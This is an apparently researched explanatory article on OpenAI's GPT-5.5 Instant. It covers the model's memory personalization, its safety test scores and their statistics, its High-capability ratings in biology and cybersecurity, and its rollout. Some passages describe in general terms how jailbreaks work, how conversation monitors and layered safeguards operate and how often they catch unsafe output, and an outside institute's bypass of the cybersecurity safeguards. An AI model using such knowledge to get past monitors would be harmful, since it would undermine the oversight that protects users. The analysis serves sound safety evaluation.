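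People using the memory-based chatbot accepted, on average, about half a plausible suggestion more than those using the ordinary one (p = 0.027). The researchers had not planned this comparison and did not correct for the many others they made, so the difference may be due to chance. Accepting a plausible suggestion is also not necessarily a mistake.

Repeated use seems to have made participants feel closer to the chatbot more than memory did. They felt closer as the days passed, but those with personalized versions felt no closer than the rest, even though they rated their chatbots as much more personalized.

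Memory may have led people to reveal more. The number of personal details in their messages grew faster with the memory-based chatbot than with the ordinary one. The average was also higher, at 3.34 compared with 3.04, but the difference in averages narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants did not report sharing more. If the effect is real, it could reinforce itself in a product like ChatGPT, because each new detail adds to what the chatbot can use to personalize later replies.

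In the first session, people with either personalized chatbot were less willing to take its advice. The memory-based chatbot had no stored memories yet, but it already had instructions to personalize. Those instructions alone may have had an effect, as in the experiment by Jain and colleagues.

Akbulut and colleagues designed their study to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. Five days is also short compared with years of stored chats. The researchers cite an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which access to past chats did not affect people's social or emotional health but did make them more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

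OpenAI has published nothing comparable for GPT-5.5 Instant. The company's test for emotional reliance scores the model's replies in simulated conversations, so it can't measure whether real users come to depend on ChatGPT when it remembers them.

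## Safety test results at launch and after two updates

In safety tests at launch, GPT-5.5 Instant was more likely than GPT-5.3 Instant to write gory or sexual content that OpenAI forbids. OpenAI published the lower scores when it released the model, and relied partly on filters outside the model. Most of the scores had risen by late June, after two updates whose announcements did not mention safety.

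### How OpenAI tests for forbidden content

OpenAI built its main test from difficult conversations from real use, because its models scored close to the maximum on an older, easier test. The model replies to each conversation, and OpenAI checks whether the reply breaks its content policy. The not_unsafe score is the share of replies that do not break the policy, so a score of 0.900 means one reply in ten broke it.

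The score does not measure helpfulness, so a model that refused every request would get 1.000. OpenAI had been trying since March to reduce needless refusals, and a model that refuses less may also answer more requests that it should refuse.

OpenAI tests the model without ChatGPT's filters, so the scores measure the model's own behavior rather than what reaches users. The hard prompts also produce far more failures than ordinary ones. In April, the slower GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy on 17.8% of the hard prompts, but OpenAI estimated that it would do so in about 0.056% of replies in ordinary use. OpenAI called its estimation method experimental and published no such estimate for GPT-5.5 Instant.

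### The launch scores

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.934 | 0.925 | 0.959 | 0.921 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.957 | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.907 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.827 | 0.904 | 0.852 | 0.923 |
| Self-harm | 0.878 | 0.884 | 0.936 | 0.836 |
| Gore | 0.703 | 0.867 | 0.766 | 0.844 |
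| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.857 | 0.940 | 0.932 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.810 | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.924 |

GPT-5.5 Instant broke the gore policy in 29.7% of its test replies, up from 13.3% for GPT-5.3 Instant. The policy covers only graphic or gratuitous gore. Help with real violence falls under a separate category, violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly better than GPT-5.3 Instant.

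OpenAI marked only the falls for gore and sexual content as statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would be likely to produce. The fall for hate, from 0.904 to 0.827, was larger than the one for sexual content but was not marked as significant.

### The paired McNemar test

OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test, which compares two models' answers to the same prompts. The test counts the prompts that only the old model passed and those that only the new model passed, and leaves out prompts that both passed or both failed. If the models were equally safe, each counted prompt would be equally likely to favour either one. The test calculates the probability, called the p-value, that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

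OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts, but the scores give clues. Those for extremism fit a set of 53 prompts, since 52/53 is 0.981 and 50/53 is 0.943. GPT-5.3 Instant passed them all, so GPT-5.5 Instant would have done worse on three prompts and better on none. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time:

p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

A fall of almost six points in the extremism score could therefore easily be chance.

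The gore scores are consistent with a set of 128 prompts, of which GPT-5.3 Instant passed 111 and GPT-5.5 Instant passed 90. GPT-5.3 Instant failed 17 prompts, so GPT-5.5 Instant can have improved on at most 17. If it improved on all 17, it did worse on 38 others, and the p-value for the difference is below 0.01. If it improved on fewer, the p-value is lower.

The two models' hate scores are consistent with 47 and 43 passes out of 52. If those counts are right, the lowest possible p-value is 0.125, so the fall could not have been statistically significant however the individual answers changed. The size of this set is less certain, because GPT-5.2 Instant's score does not match any whole number of passes out of 52.

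A smaller fall can be statistically significant if the test set has more prompts. If a new model does worse on 45 of 400 prompts and better on 25, its score falls by five points and the p-value is about 0.02. If it does worse on 11 of 100 prompts and better on 6, its score also falls by five points, but the p-value is about 0.33.

The falls that were not statistically significant may still be real. Besides the eight categories above, OpenAI published four scores for images and three for long conversations, and GPT-5.5 Instant scored below GPT-5.3 Instant on 13 of these 15 measures. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, 13 or more would fall less than 1% of the time. That figure is rough because the scores are not fully independent, but it suggests that the model had become slightly less cautious in general.

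Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a gradual decline. OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant as comparable to its predecessor on sexual content involving minors because the drop in score from 0.845 to 0.810 was not significant. But the score had fallen with every release since GPT-5.1 Instant, as the share of replies that broke the policy rose from 7.6% to 19.0%.

### Images and bias

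OpenAI's image test pairs a picture with text so that together they invite a forbidden reply. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.979 for hate, 0.969 for extremism, 0.982 for self-harm and 0.990 for erotic content. These scores were 0.008 to 0.018 lower than GPT-5.3 Instant's. OpenAI described the two models as on par.

The bias test checks whether the model treats people differently because of their names. Simulated users introduce themselves by different names, such as Brian and Ashley, and then make the same request, such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o looks for harmful stereotypes in the differences between the replies. OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts that had often produced bias in an older model. It considers them about ten times harder than ordinary ones, so it divides the result by ten.

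GPT-5.5 Instant had the worst bias score of the three models, at 0.0101, compared with 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.0093 for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI estimates that its score corresponds to about one biased difference per 100 ordinary requests. OpenAI found no meaningful difference between the models because their confidence intervals overlap. Overlap alone doesn't establish this, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant.

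### Simulated long conversations

OpenAI also simulates users who respond to what the model writes and push it toward bad replies, because a model can handle one alarming message well and still respond badly over an hour of conversation. OpenAI scores every message from the model, not just the last.

The three subjects are self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) defines the last two. "Mental health" covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and "emotional reliance" covers unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT.

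| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.818 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm | 0.913 | 0.924 | 0.976 | 0.842 |

The fall for emotional reliance means that the share of messages that broke the policy rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, about a sevenfold increase. OpenAI reported that the fall was not significant, possibly because bad messages tend to occur in the same conversations. A model that plays along with a lonely user's wish for a romantic partner will probably continue in its next reply, so 20 bad messages in one conversation are much weaker evidence of a decline than one in each of 20 conversations.

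Such scores can change quickly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that, on an earlier set of hard cases, the company's August 2025 model scored 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for mental health, while its October model scored 0.976 and 0.926. The drop in the emotional reliance score at GPT-5.5 Instant's launch was small compared with that earlier improvement.

### Jailbreaks

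A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's limits, for example by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as part of a novel. OpenAI tests its models with attacks that adapt over several messages, using strategies its staff have tried when attempting to break the models. GPT-5.5 Instant resisted these attacks less well than GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI shows the results only in a chart.

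The test is strict because a model fails if even one of an attacker's many attempts succeeds. The automatic grader must also judge every attempt correctly. If it wrongly marked 1% of harmless replies as harmful, a model that resisted 50 attempts would still have about a 39% chance of failing. OpenAI therefore called the results "directional rather than definitive". That caution is reasonable about the size of the fall, but it also applies to GPT-5.3 Instant's score, so it does not explain why the newer model did worse.

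### OpenAI's response to the lower scores

OpenAI pointed to protections outside the model. ChatGPT has a safeguard to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users, and it restricts sexual content and gore more tightly for people OpenAI believes may be under 18. A 15-year-old whom OpenAI takes for an adult would not get those tighter restrictions. OpenAI described no extra filter for gore for adults, though gore was the category with the largest fall.

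OpenAI also reviewed replies during online trials, in which some users get the new model before its full release. It found no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The review did not cover gore or sexual content, the categories with the significant falls in test results.

Online trials are also poor at detecting rare problems. In its report on GPT-5.1, OpenAI warned that such measurements have wide error bars because bad replies are very rare and the trials are fairly small. If one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong with the old model and the rate is 50% higher with the new one, a trial with 100,000 conversations per model would produce about 10 bad conversations with the old model and 15 with the new. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size. A trial that finds no increase therefore rules out a dramatic deterioration, but it could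 miss a moderate one.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes other protections already in place, which moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminded people to take breaks during long sessions.

On 14 May, nine days after the launch, OpenAI announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations that suggest a serious risk. If someone mentions wanting to hurt a former partner and later asks in a new chat how to find a person's address, the summary can alert ChatGPT to the connection. OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time.

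In deliberately hard tests spanning several conversations, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. It gave no starting rates. If these are increases in the share of safe responses, which cannot exceed 100%, the model had previously failed to respond safely at least about 28% of the time in the first group and 34% in the second.

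The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A factual mistake could make the model wrongly treat someone as suspicious. However, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries.

### The updates of 28 May and 24 June

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and for developers on 28 May "to improve response style and quality", according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The same update removed Canvas from both GPT-5.5 models. In the entry for 24 June, OpenAI promised better conversation and advice, but neither entry mentions safety.

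However, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant's replacements in August, it published new tests of the launch model and both updates. The last three rows of the table show results from the simulated long conversations.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, launch | 28 May update | 24 June update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
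| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 |
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 |
| Mental health, long | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| Emotional reliance, long | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
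| Self-harm, long | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 |

The May update cut the share of replies that broke the sexual content policy from 16.4% to 1.1%, well below GPT-5.3 Instant's 11.2%. Results for gore improved by 19 points, but only returned to about the level of GPT-5.3 Instant. Results for emotional reliance also recovered.

The June update mainly improved the handling of self-harm. In long conversations, the share of messages that broke the policy fell from 14.8% to 3.3%. OpenAI has not said what caused the improvement, but this version uses context better, which could help it connect a question about medicines with an earlier hint of suicide.

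Some scores fell between May and June. The largest drop was for sexual content involving minors, from 0.991 to 0.939. Most of the scores in that row are consistent with a test set of about 117 prompts, which would make the drop about six more failures. The June version still scored much higher than the launch version in this category.

Image scores changed less. The June version scored 0.938 for self-harm, up from 0.868 at launch, and 1.000 for erotic content, up from 0.984. The August document has no bias results.

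### Why the launch model has two sets of scores

Between May and August, the launch model's gore score fell from 0.703 to 0.604 and its hate score rose from 0.827 to 1.000, although the model had not changed. OpenAI says its policies, graders, test sets and other measurement details change over time, so scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. Results also vary somewhat between runs.

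GPT-5.3 Instant's gore score also changed, from 0.781 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) to 0.867 in May and 0.812 in August. On the August test, the launch model scored 0.604 and the June version scored 0.827. Comparing the June version's score with the launch model's May score of 0.703 would mix two measurements and understate the improvement.

Differences between two models in the same document are more informative. The table shows how far the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored above or below GPT-5.3 Instant in each document.

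| Test | Difference in May | Difference in August |
|---|---|---|
| Gore | −0.164 | −0.208 |
| Sexual content | −0.051 | −0.052 |
| Sexual content involving minors | −0.035 | −0.043 |
| Emotional reliance, long | −0.032 | −0.022 |
| Extremism | −0.057 | −0.018 |
| Hate | −0.077 | 0.000 |
| Self-harm, long | −0.011 | +0.023 |

Results for gore and sexual content fell in both rounds, which is stronger evidence of a real decline than a fall in only one. The result for emotional reliance was also lower both times, so that fall may have been real even though it was not significant in May.

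The drop in the hate score disappeared, possibly because OpenAI changed the test or its grading. OpenAI had investigated a low hate score in the April tests of GPT-5.5 Thinking and traced it to requests to translate hateful text, which do not break its policy. If the May test of GPT-5.5 Instant contained the same requests and OpenAI later removed them or corrected the grading, both Instant models' scores would have risen. OpenAI has not confirmed this for the Instant models.

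The August test may also overstate the updates' improvement over the launch version, since OpenAI could have added cases that the launch version had failed. The wider gap for gore in August fits this explanation, but the almost unchanged gap for sexual content does not.

### Results for users under 18

In the August document, OpenAI published separate tests of its rules for teenagers for the first time. These rules are stricter than those for adults on subjects such as dieting and dangerous challenges, so a reply that is acceptable for an adult can fail. Like the other test sets, these tests consist of especially hard cases.

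| Category | Launch | 28 May update | 24 June update | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.705 | 0.756 | 0.725 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.637 | 0.657 | 0.635 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.927 | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.958 | 0.982 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.789 | 0.865 | 0.832 | 0.867 |

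The updates improved the scores for sexual content but barely changed those for eating disorders. All three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant broke OpenAI's rules for teenagers in more than a third of the test conversations about eating disorders. GPT-5.6 Luna, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for free users, broke them in 19%. A typical hard case might be a 16-year-old asking for a plan to lose weight very fast, because an answer that is useful to an adult could harm a teenager.

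OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between the GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 models on these tests. The rise from 0.635 to 0.810 on the eating-disorder set is therefore encouraging but uncertain. The set would have to be small for a rise that large not to be significant.

### Releasing a default model with lower scores

The launch version was the default for 23 days before the May update. Ordinary users seldom send prompts like those in the tests, and filters could stop some of the bad replies, so the lower scores do not show that many people saw forbidden content. But OpenAI published no measurement of how much gore or sexual content reached users.

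Within about three weeks, OpenAI had a version with the same name, a shorter style and much better scores for sexual content. This suggests that it did not have to accept the lower scores to make the model more accurate and concise. OpenAI has not said whether it was already working on that improvement when it released the model. If it was, waiting for the improvement would have meant that users got a model with fewer false claims later than 5 May. It is reasonable to weigh a large fall in medical and legal errors against more frequent gore on hard prompts, but OpenAI did not publish its reasoning.

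OpenAI had made a similar choice in March with GPT-5.3 Instant, which scored 0.866 for sexual content, compared with 0.926 for GPT-5.2 Instant, and also scored lower on self-harm. OpenAI said then, too, that ChatGPT had other safeguards and that online trials showed no increase in bad responses on self-harm. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the model did not support adult content and that the company had no timeline for adding it, so the lower score for sexual content did not reflect a decision to permit erotica (*GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8% as OpenAI shifts focus*).

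By publishing the drops in its test results, OpenAI revealed a trade-off it could have kept private. It was less open about the updates. Developers who used the model in their own products learned in May that its style had changed, but OpenAI didn't publish figures on how much its handling of sexual content had changed until 6 August, ten weeks later. Until then, developers who had built extra filters around the launch version had no published reason to retest them.

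Some scores fell again in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored significantly lower than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant for gore (0.765, down from 0.827), sexual content (0.914, down from 0.970) and self-harm in long conversations (0.901, down from 0.967). OpenAI again cited its filter for erotic content, its protections for minors and online trials that showed no increase in bad responses on self-harm.

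## Why it was treated as High capability in biology and cybersecurity

GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines a High model as one that can significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, so the company must have safeguards before releasing it. The decision was partly a precaution, because the published tests don't prove that the model crossed either threshold.

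### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI defines two thresholds in each area.

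| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

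For biology, OpenAI compares the model's help with what a person could do with the tools available in 2021. A model that only repeats what a person could have found with a search engine that year does not reach the High threshold.

OpenAI can release a High model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The board can reverse the decision. Before the April 2025 revision, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025).

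A High rating therefore places a condition on release, and it is below the top level, Critical. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the August replacements, as High in cybersecurity. The first model it rated Critical in cybersecurity was Astra, in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI considered GPT-5.5 Instant below High in self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI did not run the self-improvement tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, because the more capable GPT-5.5 Thinking had not reached the threshold. This is a reasonable shortcut, although elsewhere in the same system card OpenAI attributes the conclusion to "evaluations of final checkpoints".

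### Testing the model at a setting that users did not get

OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests at xhigh reasoning effort, although it deployed the model at low effort. Its framework calls for tests that approximate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, using the highest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons.

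This makes sense because an attacker can divide a problem into small questions, try each one many times and write software that feeds the results back to the model. OpenAI can also raise the reasoning effort later without retraining the model, which could make a rating based only on low effort wrong. OpenAI regards even its results at the highest settings as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the model.

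OpenAI published no scores for these tests at low effort, so outsiders can't tell how much of the measured ability was available to ordinary ChatGPT users.

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was already planning as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores on one set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

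### Biology: four tests against experts

OpenAI used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. They mostly measure whether a model can work out why an experiment failed, because written instructions often aren't enough to make one work.

| Test | What it covers | Expert baseline | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | 350 questions about problems in virus experiments | 22.1%, the median expert | Above |
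| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions about errors in published lab procedures | 54%, the "consensus" baseline | Below |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions about things specialists learn from practice or from colleagues | 80%, the "consensus" baseline | Depends on how OpenAI counts refusals |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions about errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of experts | Below |

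The expert baseline is more demanding on TroubleshootingBench than on the virology test, where a model only has to beat the median expert. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI tested 12 experts with PhDs and set the baseline at the 80th percentile, so a model could outscore most of them and still fall below it. GPT-5.5 Instant scored below that baseline, which doesn't necessarily mean it did worse than a typical expert, but it also scored below the other OpenAI models in the comparison.

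On the tacit knowledge test, GPT-5.5 Instant sometimes refused to answer or gave a deliberately incomplete answer. It scored below 80% when OpenAI counted these responses as failures and just above 80% when it counted them as successes.

The higher score is a cautious upper limit, since the model might have got some of the questions it refused wrong if it had tried. The refusals show that OpenAI did not fully remove the model's safety behavior for this test, although its framework recommends doing so. OpenAI mentions no adjustment for refusals on the two open-ended tests, so those scores may understate the model's knowledge if it also held back there.

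### Why OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway

One result was above the expert baseline, two were below it and one was unclear, so the tests could support either rating. The framework has no formula for combining the results and, according to the forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, does not discuss the details of the capability tests. OpenAI announces the biology decision in the system card but does not explain it.

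The best reason for the decision is that the High threshold is about how much a model helps novices, while the tests compare the model with experts. Suppose a specialist can solve half of a set of laboratory problems, a model can solve a third, and a novice almost none. The model does worse than the specialist but could still help the novice a great deal, so scores below the expert baselines can't rule out High capability.

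The framework also lets OpenAI use "holistic judgment" and start work on safeguards before it formally decides that a model has crossed a threshold. By May 2026 OpenAI had done most of that work. It already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking as High in biology, so it could reuse their safeguards for Instant with relatively little extra effort.

Caution can also hinder users with harmless questions. A biology student asking why a cell culture died may get a vague answer, or a monitor may interrupt the conversation. OpenAI did not publish how often this happened with GPT-5.5 Instant.

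Outside tests covered only GPT-5.5 Thinking, the slower model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that a pre-release version outscored all the human experts on its knowledge tests, according to OpenAI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found no broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse. Both results are weak evidence about Instant, which did worse than Thinking on at least some of OpenAI's tests.

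### Cybersecurity: 10 of 13 simulated networks

OpenAI explained its cybersecurity decision more clearly. It treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High because the model's results closely matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which already had that rating.

The comparison uses three tests. The first consists of professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The second, CVE-Bench, uses real flaws in web applications inside a sealed test environment. The third, the cyber range, requires the model to complete a whole operation in a simulated network. On the first two, GPT-5.5 Instant scored above GPT-5.4 Thinking and below GPT-5.5 Thinking.

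OpenAI counts a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts works, so the score measures what a patient attacker could achieve. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would solve a puzzle about 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²). On CVE-Bench, OpenAI instead measures how often a single attempt succeeds, because an attacker who fails repeatedly is easier to detect.

On the cyber range, the model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts.

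| Model | Scenarios passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 9 of 13 | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model | 10 of 13 | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 10 of 13 | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 12 of 13 | 92.3% |

OpenAI describes Instant as significantly less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, particularly on long tasks. The cyber range alone is weak evidence for this. The two models' results differed on only two scenarios, both in favor of Thinking, and even if the models were equally capable, two differences would favor the same model half the time. Instant's lower scores on the other two tests make the conclusion more convincing.

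Chance may also explain why GPT-5.5 Instant failed a basic scenario that the other three models passed, but passed an expanded version of it. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt will pass a scenario about 56% of the time, so equally capable models can get different results.

The pass rates above are also not comparable with those OpenAI published in April, because the May comparison leaves out two scenarios that every model in the April comparison had passed. In April, GPT-5.5 Thinking passed 14 of 15 scenarios, or 93.3%.

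OpenAI acknowledges that these tests are easier than real attacks. The puzzles test isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders and fewer distractions than a real company's systems. OpenAI considers excellent results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.5 Instant failed three scenarios, so OpenAI was being cautious when it treated the model as High.

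Outside tests of GPT-5.4, Instant's closest match, support the same conclusion. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated attack on a company network that it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 never completed it and GPT-5.5 Thinking completed it in one of ten attempts. On long scenarios run by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.4 succeeded 9% of the time on average, and GPT-5.5 Thinking 26%. If Instant resembled GPT-5.4, it could have helped with parts of an attack but would rarely have finished a long one unaided.

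### The safeguards and their scores

OpenAI trains a High model to refuse dangerous requests or answer them only in general terms. Separate programs monitor conversations and can interrupt them. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that show a pattern of misuse, and it uses security controls to stop anyone from stealing the model.

OpenAI described the cybersecurity monitors on GPT-5.5 Thinking in more detail. A fast program first checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the response and blocks it if the risk is too high. This saves computing power because the slower model doesn't have to check unrelated conversations.

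GPT-5.5 Instant's own refusals were much weaker in biology than those of the Thinking models. The table shows the share of test cases with a safe response, first for the model alone and then with the monitors running.

| Biology test set | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, model alone | 99.1% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Easier synthetic prompts, model alone | 97.6% | 98.0% | 94.4% |
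| Easier synthetic prompts, with monitors | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Hardest synthetic prompts, model alone | 89.4% | 81.3% | 48.1% |
| Hardest synthetic prompts, with monitors | 97.4% | 94.9% | 92.3% |

On the hardest prompts, the model alone gave an unsafe response in 51.9% of cases. With the monitors, the figure was 7.7%. If OpenAI used the same prompts both times, the monitors stopped about 85% of what the model let through:

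(92.3 − 48.1) ÷ (100 − 48.1) = 44.2 ÷ 51.9 ≈ 0.85

The same calculation gives about 73% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Instant's failures were probably easier for the monitors to catch, because they would have included answers to obviously harmful requests that Thinking refused by itself.

In this test, OpenAI counts a response as unsafe if it gives a recipe for a weapon or too much practical detail on a subject with both peaceful and harmful uses. The synthetic prompts are also deliberately hostile. In real conversations, the model alone responded safely almost 99% of the time.

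The weakness was specific to biology. On OpenAI's cybersecurity safety tests, GPT-5.5 Instant on its own scored 97.8% on real conversations and 100% on synthetic ones, higher than GPT-5.5 Thinking's 92.8% and 97.5%. OpenAI doesn't explain why the model refused so much less reliably in biology.

### Relying on the outer layer

OpenAI's framework explicitly allows this kind of protection. The company can argue that a model refuses harmful requests, that monitors catch the ones it doesn't refuse, or that only trusted people have access. It doesn't need all three arguments for every risk.

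Using more than one layer of protection helps because a monitor only has to recognise danger, while a model has to be both helpful and safe. OpenAI can also update a monitor within days of finding a new way around the safeguards, without retraining the model. Someone trying to make a weapon would need many useful answers, so account bans can stop a person who gets past the monitor once or twice. By August 2026, OpenAI was describing monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security as "three reinforcing safeguards" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

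Pre-release testing of GPT-5.5 Thinking gives this approach some support. Expert testers got the model to give harmful biological answers, but the monitor identified the most serious attacks. OpenAI said its final safeguards blocked all the serious attacks the testers had found and verified.

The concern is that GPT-5.5 Instant had little protection apart from the monitors, which stopped 85% of its unsafe responses. If they had stopped only 73%, as they did for GPT-5.5 Thinking, about 14% of the hardest prompts would have produced an unsafe response, nearly twice the published figure. If the monitors had failed completely, more than half of those prompts would have produced one, compared with fewer than one in five for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

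Layers also help less if one trick defeats several of them. In six hours of expert work, the UK AI Security Institute found a single method that bypassed GPT-5.5 Thinking's cybersecurity safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error prevented the institute from checking the final version. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT 5.5: The System Card* (2026) that testers of similar skill would probably need only modestly more than six hours to break in again. He thought that making misuse sufficiently annoying mostly works but can still fail.

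GPT-5.5 Instant's weaker refusals were more serious because it was the default model. Anyone with a free account could use it, and OpenAI couldn't restrict it to trusted people. But it was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking and ran at low effort, so a well-informed attacker would probably prefer Thinking. The subscription needed for Thinking was a small obstacle, and even with monitors, that model gave an unsafe response to 5.1% of the hardest prompts. Instant's weaker refusals therefore probably added only modest danger, as long as the monitors worked.

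It is harder to judge whether 92.3% was good enough. The framework calls for OpenAI to set a target for how well each safeguard must work, but the company published no target for this one. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Thinking, OpenAI reported that the Safety Advisory Group had found the cybersecurity safeguards sufficient. In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, it reported no such finding for biology or cybersecurity and promised only to monitor the safeguards after release and keep improving them.

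## Rollout, retirement and replacement by GPT-5.6

GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model for about three months, from 5 May 2026 to the week of 6 August. OpenAI updated it twice in that time, so people used three versions under one name. The launch version lasted 23 days, the May update 27 days and the June update about six weeks.

### How OpenAI changes a default model

OpenAI usually releases a new model to some accounts or plans first and adds the rest over hours, days or weeks. This spreads the load on its computers and lets it halt a release before a fault reaches every user. In May, it began releasing GPT-5.5 Instant to all plans on the first day of the rollout, but free users didn't get the stronger personalization until June.

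Other companies' products can switch to a new model later than ChatGPT itself. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's devices, can pass requests to ChatGPT, but MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) said it was unclear when those requests would start going to GPT-5.5 Instant.

Old chats also move to the new model. When someone reopened a chat from April, GPT-5.5 Instant continued from GPT-5.3 Instant's answers. OpenAI warns that replies in older chats may differ for this reason. The new model can also build on the old one's mistakes. A user who suspects this can ask ChatGPT to retry the earlier answer, or ask the question in a new chat.

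After the change, paying users could keep using GPT-5.3 Instant for three months before OpenAI retired it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT a smarter sharper default model free for everyone*. They could select it under "Configure" in the model menu, where OpenAI lists older models. Free users did not have this option.

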